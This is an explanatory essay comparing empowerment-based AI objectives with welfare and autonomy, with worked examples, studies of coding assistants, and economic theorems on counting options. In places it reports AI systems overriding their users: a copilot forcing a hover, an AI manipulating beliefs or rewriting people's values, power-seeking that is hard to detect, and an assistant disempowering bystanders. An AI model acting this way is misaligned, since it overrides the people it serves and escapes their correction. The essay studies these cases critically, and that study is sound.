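# Human empowerment as an aim for AI: how it differs from welfare, and whose empowerment should count

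## What empowerment, welfare and autonomy mean

Designers of AI assistants usually have the system infer what a person wants from what the person says and does, and then deliver it. Researchers who favour human empowerment as an aim would drop the inference and have the system increase the person's power to bring about whatever they might want. The term "empowerment" and much of the mathematics come from a measure of control that three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire published in 2005, with animals and robots in mind. Welfare and autonomy are much older ideas from moral philosophy, and how closely either corresponds to that measure is an open question.

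Take a programmer who has typed the first line of a function that is to list a shop's customers. Her coding assistant is a language model trained on a great deal of other people's code. It assigns a high probability to her wanting the newest customers first, and it could write all forty lines on that basis. Or it could write the six lines that any version of the function needs and stop where she has to choose an order. If the guess is right, the forty lines save her time. If it is wrong, she has the trouble that Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe as common among software developers: she accepts a large block and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. (She can always delete the block, so strictly speaking no outcome has become impossible. The others have become slower to reach, and since the measures below either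 stop after a set number of steps or discount what comes late, the delay tends to lower the score.)

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any organism would do well to increase. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and they argued that having more of any of these lets an individual do more. To measure this, they used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and treated an action as a message that the agent sends into its own future. Counting the available actions would not be enough, because many actions lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results.

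The quantity they needed is mutual information. It gives, in bits, how much an observer of the later state S learns on average about which action A the agent took:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(s|a) is the probability of state s after action a, p(a) is how often the agent takes that action, and p(s) is how often the state comes about overall. If the same state follows whatever the agent does, the sum is zero. Since the result depends on how often the agent takes each action, Klyubin and colleagues took the largest value that any spread of actions could give, which information theorists call the channel capacity:

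Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all distributions p(a)

A may be a whole sequence of n actions, with S the state n steps later.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors that always open, each leading to a different room. If she uses them equally often, the room she ends up in shows which of the four doors she took, which is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information. If she can reach k outcomes with certainty, the figure is log₂ k. Doubling the number of outcomes therefore adds one bit, while a fifth door into a room she can already reach adds nothing. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, calculates this figure for a simulated agent on a grid that can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. The agent can reach 5 cells in one move (2.32 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits). Adding a box that the agent can push and perceive raises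 the five-move figure to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can then also control where the box ends up.

Unreliable control reduces empowerment. For example, a lamp might have a two-way switch that fails one time in ten, making the lamp do the opposite of what the person chose. A perfect switch would give her two sure outcomes, and so 1 bit of empowerment. With the faulty switch, the best spread of her choices is still half and half, but someone observing the lamp can't be sure which way she pressed. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate removes nearly half her empowerment because the lamp gives no sign of having failed. If it only flickered when the switch failed, instead of doing the opposite, the observer would know which presses to disregard, and her empowerment would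 be 0.9 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues took the "later state" to be a reading of the agent's own sensor. In their example, a neurosurgeon can see that you are able to make a particular neuron fire, but that control does not count towards your empowerment if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) keep this condition in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, where they describe the measure as how far an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Researchers who apply the measure to people with AI assistants generally replace the sensor reading with the state of the environment. This is convenient, but an assistant could then credit a person with influence she never notices.

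Empowerment also measures only what someone could do, regardless of what she goes on to do or whether any of it is worth doing. In an example from the 2005 papers, an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes gains empowerment from the flash, whether or not the flash is useful in the ordinary sense. A dead agent has no empowerment, since all its actions have the same effect. The authors summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and the condition that everything else be equal matters a good deal when the agent is a person with plans.

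### Effective empowerment

An assistant that works alongside someone has a record of what she does. It has no record of the best possible spread of actions, which she may never come near. For this reason Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum with the value under the person's actual behaviour and called the result effective empowerment. At each moment t they take the mutual information between the person's present action a and the state s⁺ at a randomly drawn later moment (usually soon, occasionally far off), and they add these up over time:

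Effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

The factor γ, which is just below 1, makes later moments count for less. The expectation is taken over how the person and the assistant actually behave.

This seems a small amendment, and it changes the meaning a good deal. Return to the hall, and let the woman take the kitchen door every single time. Her action never varies, so there is nothing for her later whereabouts to reveal about it, and her effective empowerment is zero. Ellis and colleagues state the general rule: the mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the person's next action, that is, how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows the present situation. If she took the kitchen door nine times in ten and the study door otherwise, she would score 0.47 bits, and if she split her visits evenly between the two, 1 bit. The hall is the same in all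 these cases and she could walk through any of the four doors, which is why her empowerment in the 2005 sense stays at 2 bits throughout. (Unpredictability is only a ceiling. Someone who turns a disconnected dial at random is as unpredictable as can be and also scores zero.)

So a low score may mean that a person is stuck or that she knows exactly what she wants. Ellis and colleagues make use of this ambiguity. Their assistant learns to write text that is predictable under a language model and to stop once the accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold. They reason that when a programmer types predictable code, her actions carry little information about where the program will go. In the customer example, the assistant would write the six routine lines and, ideally, stop at the sort order. The method assumes that people would gladly hand over their predictable choices, but some of those choices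 matter a lot to the people who make them.

Even specialists can confuse the two measures. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses effective empowerment, computed over a person's next several actions together. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key scores higher even if it does not choose to leave. That is true of the maximum, but under the formula they give, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing to the score.

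### Goal-based power

Neither measure described so far refers to anything a person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider this the main defect because they take power to be the capability to attain goals. They define a goal simply as a set of states of the world in which the person would count it as attained. The AI system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would behave if she had each of them, but it does not need to know which goal she has.

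For every goal they then compute C, the discounted probability that she attains it. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average value that C will have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor a little below 1, so that with a factor of 0.99 a goal that she is sure to reach in three steps has a C of 0.97. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

with the sum running over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) greater than 1. Leaving the discount aside, k goals that she can attain for certain contribute 1 each, and the result is log₂ k, as with empowerment. The exponent comes into play when attainment is uncertain. At ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, a goal that she would attain half the time counts as a quarter of a sure one.

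*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the clearest example of what the exponent ζ is for. One person chooses between two sure outcomes, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another chooses between two coins, one that lands on outcome A or B and one that lands on C or D. Whichever outcome she wants, she can pick a coin that gives it half the time, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 4 × ½ = 2, and the choice between coins would be worth the same 1 bit as the choice between sure outcomes.

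Zero is a harsh score for the choice between the coins, which somebody who dreads A and B would be very glad to have. The 2005 measure gives that choice one bit, because the result always shows which coin she picked. The score also depends on the list of goals. If "A or B" and "C or D" are added as separate goals, she can attain each with certainty, so the sum becomes 3 and the coins score 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for example when some goals come in many more variants than others, and they sketch a version that treats each state of the world as one goal.

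The argument that ζ should exceed 1 is stronger than the argument that it should be exactly 2. The first follows from a set of axioms. The decisive axiom is a preference for reliability, which requires power to increase when some attainability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The argument for exactly 2 rests mainly on symmetry. When each of k outcomes happens with probability 1/k regardless of what the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of what the person would have with full control. This argument uses no evidence about how much people mind unreliability, yet the value of ζ can change which of two situations counts as giving a person more power. For example, a choice among three coin flips, each between two different outcomes, ranks above a choice between two sure outcomes when ζ is 1.1 and below it when ζ is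 2.

The measures give these values in bits, with ζ at 2, no discount, and only the single final outcomes as goals:

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure outcomes, person uses all equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four sure outcomes, person always picks the same one | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-way switch that fails 10% of the time, both positions in equal use | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
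| Two coins over four outcomes, both in equal use | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The woman who always goes to the kitchen has 2 bits of goal-based power only if she would take another door when she wanted what lay behind it. If she would go to the kitchen out of habit whatever her goal, she is certain to achieve one goal but cannot achieve the other three, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham account for this through the model of behaviour, which can include bounded rationality, meaning the limits of attention, knowledge and skill that sometimes lead people to choose what does not serve their goal.

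### Welfare and autonomy

A door to a room full of poison gas would count the same as the kitchen door in every column of that table, as long as the formula covers nothing beyond the doorway. Heitzig and Potham make this neutrality an explicit axiom: a person's power may depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Welfare, by contrast, is how well a person's life goes for that person, so it can't treat food and poison gas as equal.

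Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and they usually sort the theories into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, often provided that they would still want it if they understood it properly. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or desires them.

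Myers and colleagues give an example that helps compare the three accounts. A couple who have a child can no longer holiday in many of the places they could before, so in that respect they have fewer options. A hedonist would compare how life feels with the child and without. On a desire account, whether the couple are better off depends largely on how much they wanted a child, and on an objective account, parenthood may be one of the goods on the list. The number of holiday destinations affects each of these judgements only indirectly, if at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025) call power "essential for wellbeing", but they do not tie the claim to any of these accounts, and it is more plausible on some than on others.

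Autonomy means governing one's own life by reasons and values that are one's own. Having options is at most one condition of it. A man whose friends have lied to him about what lies behind the doors still has four doors, and he is hardly governing himself when he picks one. This can happen on the goal-based measure too: Heitzig and Potham note that a system built to increase it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour, where true ones would make everybody's goals harder to attain. And a woman with a single road open to her may follow it for reasons that are entirely hers. (Some philosophers put autonomy on the objective list, in which case a loss of autonomy is also a loss of welfare, but the two remain different things to measure.)

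Anyone who would make empowerment the aim of an AI system has to say when, if ever, having more power makes a person better off or more autonomous. They also have to say whose power should count. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that works for a manager and keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms at the best hours. This lets the manager do more, but her colleagues can do less, even though the assistant does not aim to obstruct them. The colleagues never agreed to its use.

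## Why more power might be expected to make people better off

### The argument from unknown goals

The argument for empowerment starts from the fact that an assistant may misjudge what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives several reasons: people often act against the goals they state, they may not know their own goals, and what they want changes. An assistant that pursues a slightly mistaken goal very competently can do a lot of harm.

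Most goals are easier to reach with more power. Money, health and free time are useful both to someone who wants to sail round the world and to someone who wants to raise four children. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to seek the same means, which writers on AI safety call instrumental convergence. They usually treat it as a problem, because it gives a capable AI system with almost any goal a reason to gather power for itself. Researchers who favour human empowerment hope to use it to help people. If power helps with most goals, an AI system that increases people's power will serve them without having to know what their goals are.

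Two more things have to be true for this to follow. Reaching her goals has to make the person better off, which a desire theorist will mostly grant and a hedonist will want to check case by case. And the goals she actually has must be among the many that power helps with. "Most goals" is a claim about possible goals, including a great many that nobody has ever had. If some kind of power helps with 99 possible goals and gets in the way of the hundredth, and nearly everyone has the hundredth, then raising that power makes it harder for nearly everyone to get what they want. (The argument also leaves out everybody else whom her new power might affect.)

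### Salge and Polani's version

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) consider robots that work close to people. The three laws, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, with the earlier laws overriding the later ones. A robot can follow them only if it understands words like "harm" and "order". Salge and Polani instead use heuristics based on empowerment, which require no understanding of language. The robot looks after itself by keeping its own empowerment high, and protects its human partner by keeping hers high. It also responds to what she does.

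A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to protect her, because injury would reduce what she can do and death would end it. It also has a reason to leave her door open, whereas a robot ordered to prevent all harm might lock her indoors. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define an ethics for machines from the top down. Salge and Polani support the approach with proof-of-principle scenarios and claim fairly little for it. They want a generic guideline for what a robot should do in the first place. Keeping a person safe and able to act seems a sensible default for a robot that knows nothing else about her.

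Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added human empowerment to the reward for training assistants. As a proxy for channel capacity, they used the variety of final states that random behaviour reaches, which takes less computation. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained simulated agents to help another agent by keeping many states within its reach. One of them learned to open a door for the other agent.

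### Cannell's version

Jacob Cannell (2022) makes a much bolder claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about AI systems more capable than people. He argues that a safe AI does not need an accurate and detailed model of human values, because it "simply needs to empower us". He compares a selfish AI with an altruistic one. The selfish AI predicts possible futures, locates itself in each of them, and acts to bring about the one in which it has the most power. The altruistic AI could do exactly the same, except that it would locate humans and seek the future in which they have the most power. Any technical obstacle to building the altruistic system would then also be an obstacle to building the selfish one, so anyone who thinks that a power-seeking AI is feasible should think that a human-empowering one is feasible too. Cannell admits that both systems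 would begin by gathering resources for themselves, and that people would find it very hard to tell which kind they had built from what it said or did.

Cannell prefers power to learned values because values drift. A model of what people want today contains errors, and these compound as people change. In the comments under the essay, he gives a rough formula. Let V be how much a person really values a state of the world and P how much power she has in it. One planner maximizes the sum of βᵗV over time and another maximizes the sum of βᵗP, where β is a discount factor. Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values, the two planners choose nearly the same course of action as β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts for almost as much as the present.

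Cannell concedes that the formula leaves out the short term. Someone who spends $100 on a nice meal gives up some power for something else, and an assistant that considered only her long-term power would always prefer that she keep the money. Cannell writes that empowerment is "only a good bound of the long term component" of what people want, and that this is why the title includes "(almost)". For the short term he would use a learned model of human values, which brings back some of the inference the argument was meant to avoid. He expects the short-term part to be much easier to model than the long-term part.

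Whether empowerment makes people better off may depend on how far ahead it is measured. One commenter pointed to an experiment in *AvE*, in which an empowerment-based copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead after touchdown. Franzmeyer and colleagues' work gives him some support. In one of their mazes, a tunnel with few exits led to another agent's reward. The assistant blocked that agent's way into the tunnel when its planning horizon was short, but moved aside when the horizon was longer.

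A longer horizon doesn't help with the meal, however, and people do not live long enough for saving always to pay. Cannell accepts that a person's power falls to nothing at death and that this limits how far the convergence can go. He expects people eventually to escape the limit by becoming posthuman, and for anyone who doesn't share that expectation the "almost" in his title covers a large part of life. (Commenters also pressed him on suicide, which an AI of this kind would always oppose.)

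In another exchange, about autonomy, a commenter asked how the formula would distinguish between two things an AI could do on a Monday: gather resources to hand to a person on Tuesday, or brainwash her into being more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday on she gathered more for herself. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth directly. That may be true, but it protects her values only while changing them is inefficient. In the essay, he allows that human minds could eventually become the bottleneck and that the AI would then seek to change them, and he thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. Even if he is right, a person whose values an AI rewrites to make her more effective loses autonomy as she gains power.

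Cannell also points out that the original measure counts power that nobody could use. Some string of characters that you could type today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If empowerment is the most that a person's actions could achieve, that money is in a sense already yours. But you will never find the string, so it doesn't help you reach any of your goals. He concludes that a workable measure would have to count only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

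### How much depends on the spread of goals

Suppose a woman might want to go to any one of four places on a Friday night. The probability that she wants to go home is 0.97, and the probability for each of the other three places is 0.01. Her assistant can afford either a taxi that will certainly take her home or a travel pass that covers the other three places but not her home. The table shows her power under each arrangement and how often she would get where she wanted to go.

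| Arrangement | Power | Success with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Success if all four goals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi home | 0 bits | 97% | 25% |
| Pass for the three other places | 1.58 bits | 3% | 75% |

An assistant that maximizes power buys the pass in both cases, since neither the taxi nor the pass depends on what she wants. Whether the pass serves her depends entirely on the spread of goals. With only these two arrangements on offer, the taxi is the better choice whenever the chance that she wants to go home is above one half. (If the assistant could afford both, she would have 2 bits and would always get where she wanted. The measures come apart only when opening some options means neglecting another, but limited time and money make that a common situation.)

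So the argument from unknown goals is strongest when goals are hard to guess, and it weakens as assistants get better at guessing them. Changing goals can restore some of its force. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the woman forms a new goal, with all four places equally likely. After n years, the probability that she wants to go home is 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls to about one half at ten years. If the assistant were choosing an arrangement for use after that, the pass would be the better bet. This is a simple example of Cannell's point about the long term, and the result again depends on an assumption about how goals are spread. If people who form a new goal still want to go home 97% of the time, the taxi remains the better bet however far ahead the assistant plans.

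The same assumption appears in the most exact version of the argument, a theorem by Myers and colleagues. They represent what a person wants as a reward attached to each state of the world, and they consider the average reward she would collect over a whole spread of possible rewards. The spread can stand for uncertainty about one person or for a population of people who want different things. They prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of this average reward, under the following conditions:

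- The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best.
- The rewards have a uniform spread: apart from a shift and a rescaling, every way of dividing a fixed total among the states is equally likely.
- Some behaviour of the person and the assistant gives every state a chance of being reached.
- The horizon is long enough, with the discount factor γ close to 1.

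A lower bound is a fairly weak guarantee. If the average reward is well above the bound, an assistant can raise the bound while the average goes down. The average can also be high even when a person with unusual wants does badly.

The uniform spread is the condition that matters most for the woman with the taxi. With four states, it gives each the same reward on average, which corresponds to the last column of the table. The chance that a draw gives the first state at least 97% of the total is 0.03³, or 27 in a million, so people with preferences as lopsided as hers are very rare under this spread. The theorem therefore shows that empowerment is a reasonable aim for an assistant that has no information about which states people prefer. It doesn't show that assistants lack this information, and economists and philosophers have other objections to counting all goals equally.

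Myers and colleagues also tested their method with a simulated human in a grid of obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. According to the project page for *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, their method did better than earlier ones that also assist without knowing the human's reward. That comparison doesn't show whether an assistant that tried to infer the reward would have been more helpful.

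### When empowerment and goal-based power agree

It seems almost true by definition that more power makes goals easier to reach, if power means Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power, which adds up how reliably a person could attain each possible goal. It is much less obvious if power means empowerment, which is about influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) relates the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

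Their main result is easiest to follow in a hall with four doors, each of which now sticks one time in ten. A woman wants to enter one of the four rooms, and to an observer all four are equally likely, so there are 2 bits to learn. The observer guesses that she wanted whichever room she ends up in, and is right at least 90% of the time. A standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when a guess is this good. Here the limit is 0.47 bits for whether the guess is wrong, plus 0.1 × log₂ 3, or 0.16 bits, for which of the other rooms she wanted. The observer has therefore learned at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits. Since her goal can affect what happens only through her actions, her actions must have carried at least that much information, and empowerment is the most they could carry. Her empowerment is at least 1.37 bits. (The true figure is 1.8 bits if she has one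 try and stays in the hall when a door sticks.)

In general, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor set by goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actual behaviour carries ≤ empowerment

and that the floor rises with goal-based power. When every goal is certain to be attained, the floor reaches its maximum of log₂ N for N goals. The value of 1.37 bits uses an exponent ζ of 1; with the value of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the guaranteed floor is only about 1 bit. The proof of the floor assumes that the observer considers all the goals equally likely, that no course of events satisfies two of them at once, and that none has been attained at the start. It also assumes a fixed number of steps and that everyone can see the whole state of the world.

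So high goal-based power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal-based power. The paper shows this with an example equivalent to this one. A person has three moves in which to enter one of four rooms, and each room is one of her possible goals. Under one robot policy, the rooms stay locked, but she has a board of seven switches. At each move she can flip any one of them or wait, which makes eight choices. Her empowerment over three moves is therefore 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but she can't attain any of her goals. Under the other policy, the switches do nothing and the rooms are unlocked. She can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third move, or never, which makes 13 possible histories. Her empowerment is only log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, but she is certain to attain whichever goal she has.

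An assistant that maximized empowerment would give her the switches, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the switches still score higher, by 6 bits to 2.32, if only the final state counts, as in the 2005 definition. Goal-based power reverses the ranking. It is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with working doors and minus infinity with the switches, because the sum inside the logarithm is then zero. An everyday equivalent might be an app with hundreds of display settings and no way to cancel the subscription.

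Revelation is also possible without attainment. Suppose someone rewires a machine with two buttons so that each delivers what the other used to, and the user keeps pressing the button that used to work. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer her goal from what comes out. In the paper's example, revelation stays at 0.9 bits while success falls from 90% to zero. Empowerment stays the same too, because her presses make as much difference as before. A real user would usually notice and switch buttons, so this matters most where people can't easily learn from their mistakes.

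The paper also includes a simulation of 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, in which every outcome is a possible goal and nobody has tampered with the controls. The order of the quantities held in all of them. The researchers sorted the situations into groups of 50 and checked which one in each group scored highest on each measure. The top situation was the same for empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of groups, and for revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 about 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it with a coin flip. Empowerment is a decent guide to goal attainment under these favourable conditions, but the switchboard example shows that it can be a very poor one when a person could control many things and cares about few of them.

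The safer version of the argument from unknown goals therefore needs a list of possible goals. Checking whether people keep their power seems to require even more information. The paper derives a second floor, for cases where goals overlap, from how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how often they would do so by chance. Operators could estimate both rates from a deployed system's logs, but only if they knew which goal each person was pursuing. The researchers do not claim that any of these quantities would by itself be a safe objective for an AI system.

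### Coding assistants that stop early

Ellis and colleagues ran the most practical test so far, using an assistant that writes code and stops where the program becomes hard to predict. They trained it on 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, each with a solution by a language model that later played the human. They cut each solution off at a random point, and the assistant learned to supply the code that came next, up to the stopping point. The model that estimated how predictable the code was was not given the problem the code was meant to solve.

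In the simulations, the language model playing the programmer knew the problem, accepted or rejected each suggestion, and wrote its own code as well. Ellis and colleagues compared their assistant with several others. Some had no special training, and some of these had a cap on the length of their suggestions. Others had learned to continue the programmer's text for a fixed or random length. The table shows the share of 554 contest problems for which the finished program passed every test.

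| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Trained to stop early | Best of the other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The advantage is clear in every row except the fifth, where the two-point difference is about the size of the standard error. (The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned rival, but the average calculated from the paper's success rates is roughly 90% to 120%, depending on the rival. The largest improvement for any single pairing is close to 192%.) Short suggestions alone do not explain the results. When Llama played the programmer, it accepted more suggestions from untrained assistants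 capped at ten tokens, or word fragments, but still produced fewer correct programs.

These results support the idea that an assistant can help with a task without first working out what the task is, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The assistant had learned from solutions by the same model that it then helped, so it was unusually well suited to that programmer's habits. Ellis and colleagues also report no simulation in which the programmer worked alone, so the figures only compare assistants with one another.

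They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first for up to 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant had been trained to stop early, and the other was an untrained model with a cap of 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more in practice (p = 0.015). Eleven (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

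Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. After accepting a suggestion, people deleted an average of 9.56 characters, compared with 12.91 for the other assistant. But if the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted a larger share of the accepted text, 22% compared with 16%.

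The threshold for a continuation's overall probability was about 80% in the simulations but only about 6% in the user study. The researchers chose the lower threshold because people in a pilot had tended to prefer it. So although the training used no human feedback, human preferences helped decide how much the assistant would write.

The study's evidence about usefulness is that most of these programmers preferred an assistant that suggested less and stopped sooner. It provides little evidence about welfare. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved more of the problem with either assistant, and they did not ask what people learned or whether they felt that the program was their own work. They also did not measure empowerment, and people might like brief suggestions for reasons unrelated to power, such as having less to read. Finally, the argument concerns assistants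 that do not know what people's goals are, but each participant had one assigned problem with fixed tests and no chance to change goals halfway through.

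## Whether freedom can be measured by counting options

Economists faced the problem of unknown goals well before anyone proposed human empowerment as an aim for AI. They usually value an option set, the outcomes a person can choose from, by its best option alone. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the usual method, Jill is as well off when engineering is the only job open to her as when she has a wide range of good careers, since she would choose engineering either way. Many people feel that the wide range gives her something more. If that something is freedom, we should be able to say which of two option sets has more of it.

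### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from conditions that any ranking of option sets by freedom might have to meet. Write A R B if set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A P B if it gives strictly more, and A I B if the two are level. The ranking has to be transitive, so that A R B and B R C together imply A R C. Beyond that there are three axioms:

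- No-choice axiom: {x} I {y} for any options x and y. Two people with one option each are equally free, whatever the options are.
- Monotonicity: {x, y} P {x} whenever x and y are different. Having two options is better than having only one of them.
- Independence: if option c is in neither A nor B, then A R B exactly when A ∪ {c} R B ∪ {c}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, never changes their order.

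In the only ranking that satisfies all of this, A gives at least as much freedom as B exactly when A contains at least as many options.

The proof swaps options one at a time. For the sets {a, b} and {c, d}, the no-choice axiom gives {a} I {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} I {c, b}. The axiom also gives {b} I {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} I {d, c}. Together these results give {a, b} I {c, d}, and the same swapping shows that any two sets of equal size rank equally. For sets of different sizes, adding c to both sides of {a, b} P {a} gives {a, b, c} P {a, c}. Since {a, c} ranks equally with every other pair, any set of three options ranks above any set of two, and the same step works for larger sets.

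Pattanaik and Xu describe the axioms as plausible and the result as the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". The principle is naive in that it ignores what the options are.

Empowerment gives exactly this ranking when each action has only one possible result, because log₂ k rises with the number of outcomes k. It also satisfies the axioms. Any single outcome gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, a second raises the figure to 1, and adding a new outcome to both sets turns k and m into k + 1 and m + 1, which keeps their order. The logarithm changes only the size of the gaps, so a second option adds a whole bit while a ninth adds 0.17. That would matter to an assistant weighing one person's options against another's, but it doesn't change which of two sets ranks higher for the same person.

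Foster reports the economist Walter Bossert's criticism that the theorem leaves out uncertainty by assuming people fully control what they get. The information-theoretic measure improves on counting here because it extends the count to unreliable controls. The lamp switch that fails one time in ten gives 0.53 bits, which is equivalent to 2^0.53, or about 1.4, sure options.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power can also reduce to counting options, through their axiom of neutrality between goals. If each single outcome is one goal and everything is certain, the axiom implies that any two sets of the same size give the same power. This is stronger than the no-choice axiom, which covers only sets of size one. If another attainable goal also always means more power, then sets are ranked by how many options they contain, without any need for independence. Goal-based power therefore has the same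 faults as counting options, unless the list of possible goals corrects them.

Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is responsible for the result, because weakening the other two axioms still leaves only rankings that don't depend on what the options are. If monotonicity requires only that a second option not reduce freedom, just two rankings satisfy the axioms, counting and a trivial one that ranks all option sets equally. If independence is weakened too, so that it applies when options are added but removing a shared option may change the order, the axioms also allow rankings that count options only up to some ceiling, such as three. Foster suggests a charitable reading, on which the theorem describes what is left to measure when nobody knows anything about the options except that they differ. An assistant with no information about what people prefer is in that position.

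### Terrible options, similar options and finer descriptions

Amartya Sen, the economist who began much of this literature, objected that counting options treats a choice among three terrible options as just as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. His best-known example, which Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) quote in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, compares a person who can get home only by hopping on one leg with a person who can get home only by walking normally. Sen found it absurd to say that the two have the same effective freedom, but the no-choice axiom implies that they do, because each has only one option. The example also counts against monotonicity, since permission to hop does not seem to make someone who can already walk home any freer.

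An assistant that maximized the number of options a person has would lock the kitchen in order to open two rooms full of poison gas. A longer planning horizon would rule out the gas, because a dead person has no later options. It doesn't help much with options that are merely unpleasant, such as hopping home, because the person who hops arrives tired but can still choose how to spend the evening.

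Counting also ignores how similar the options are. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle. Counting ranks the first person as freer, by 10 options to 2 (3.32 bits to 1), though the choice between walking and cycling is arguably more substantial. The axiom at fault is independence. Suppose one person can only walk on the north side of the street, another can only cycle, and the two are equally free. If both can now also walk on the south side, the walker gains almost nothing and the cyclist gains a real alternative, but independence implies that they are still equally free.

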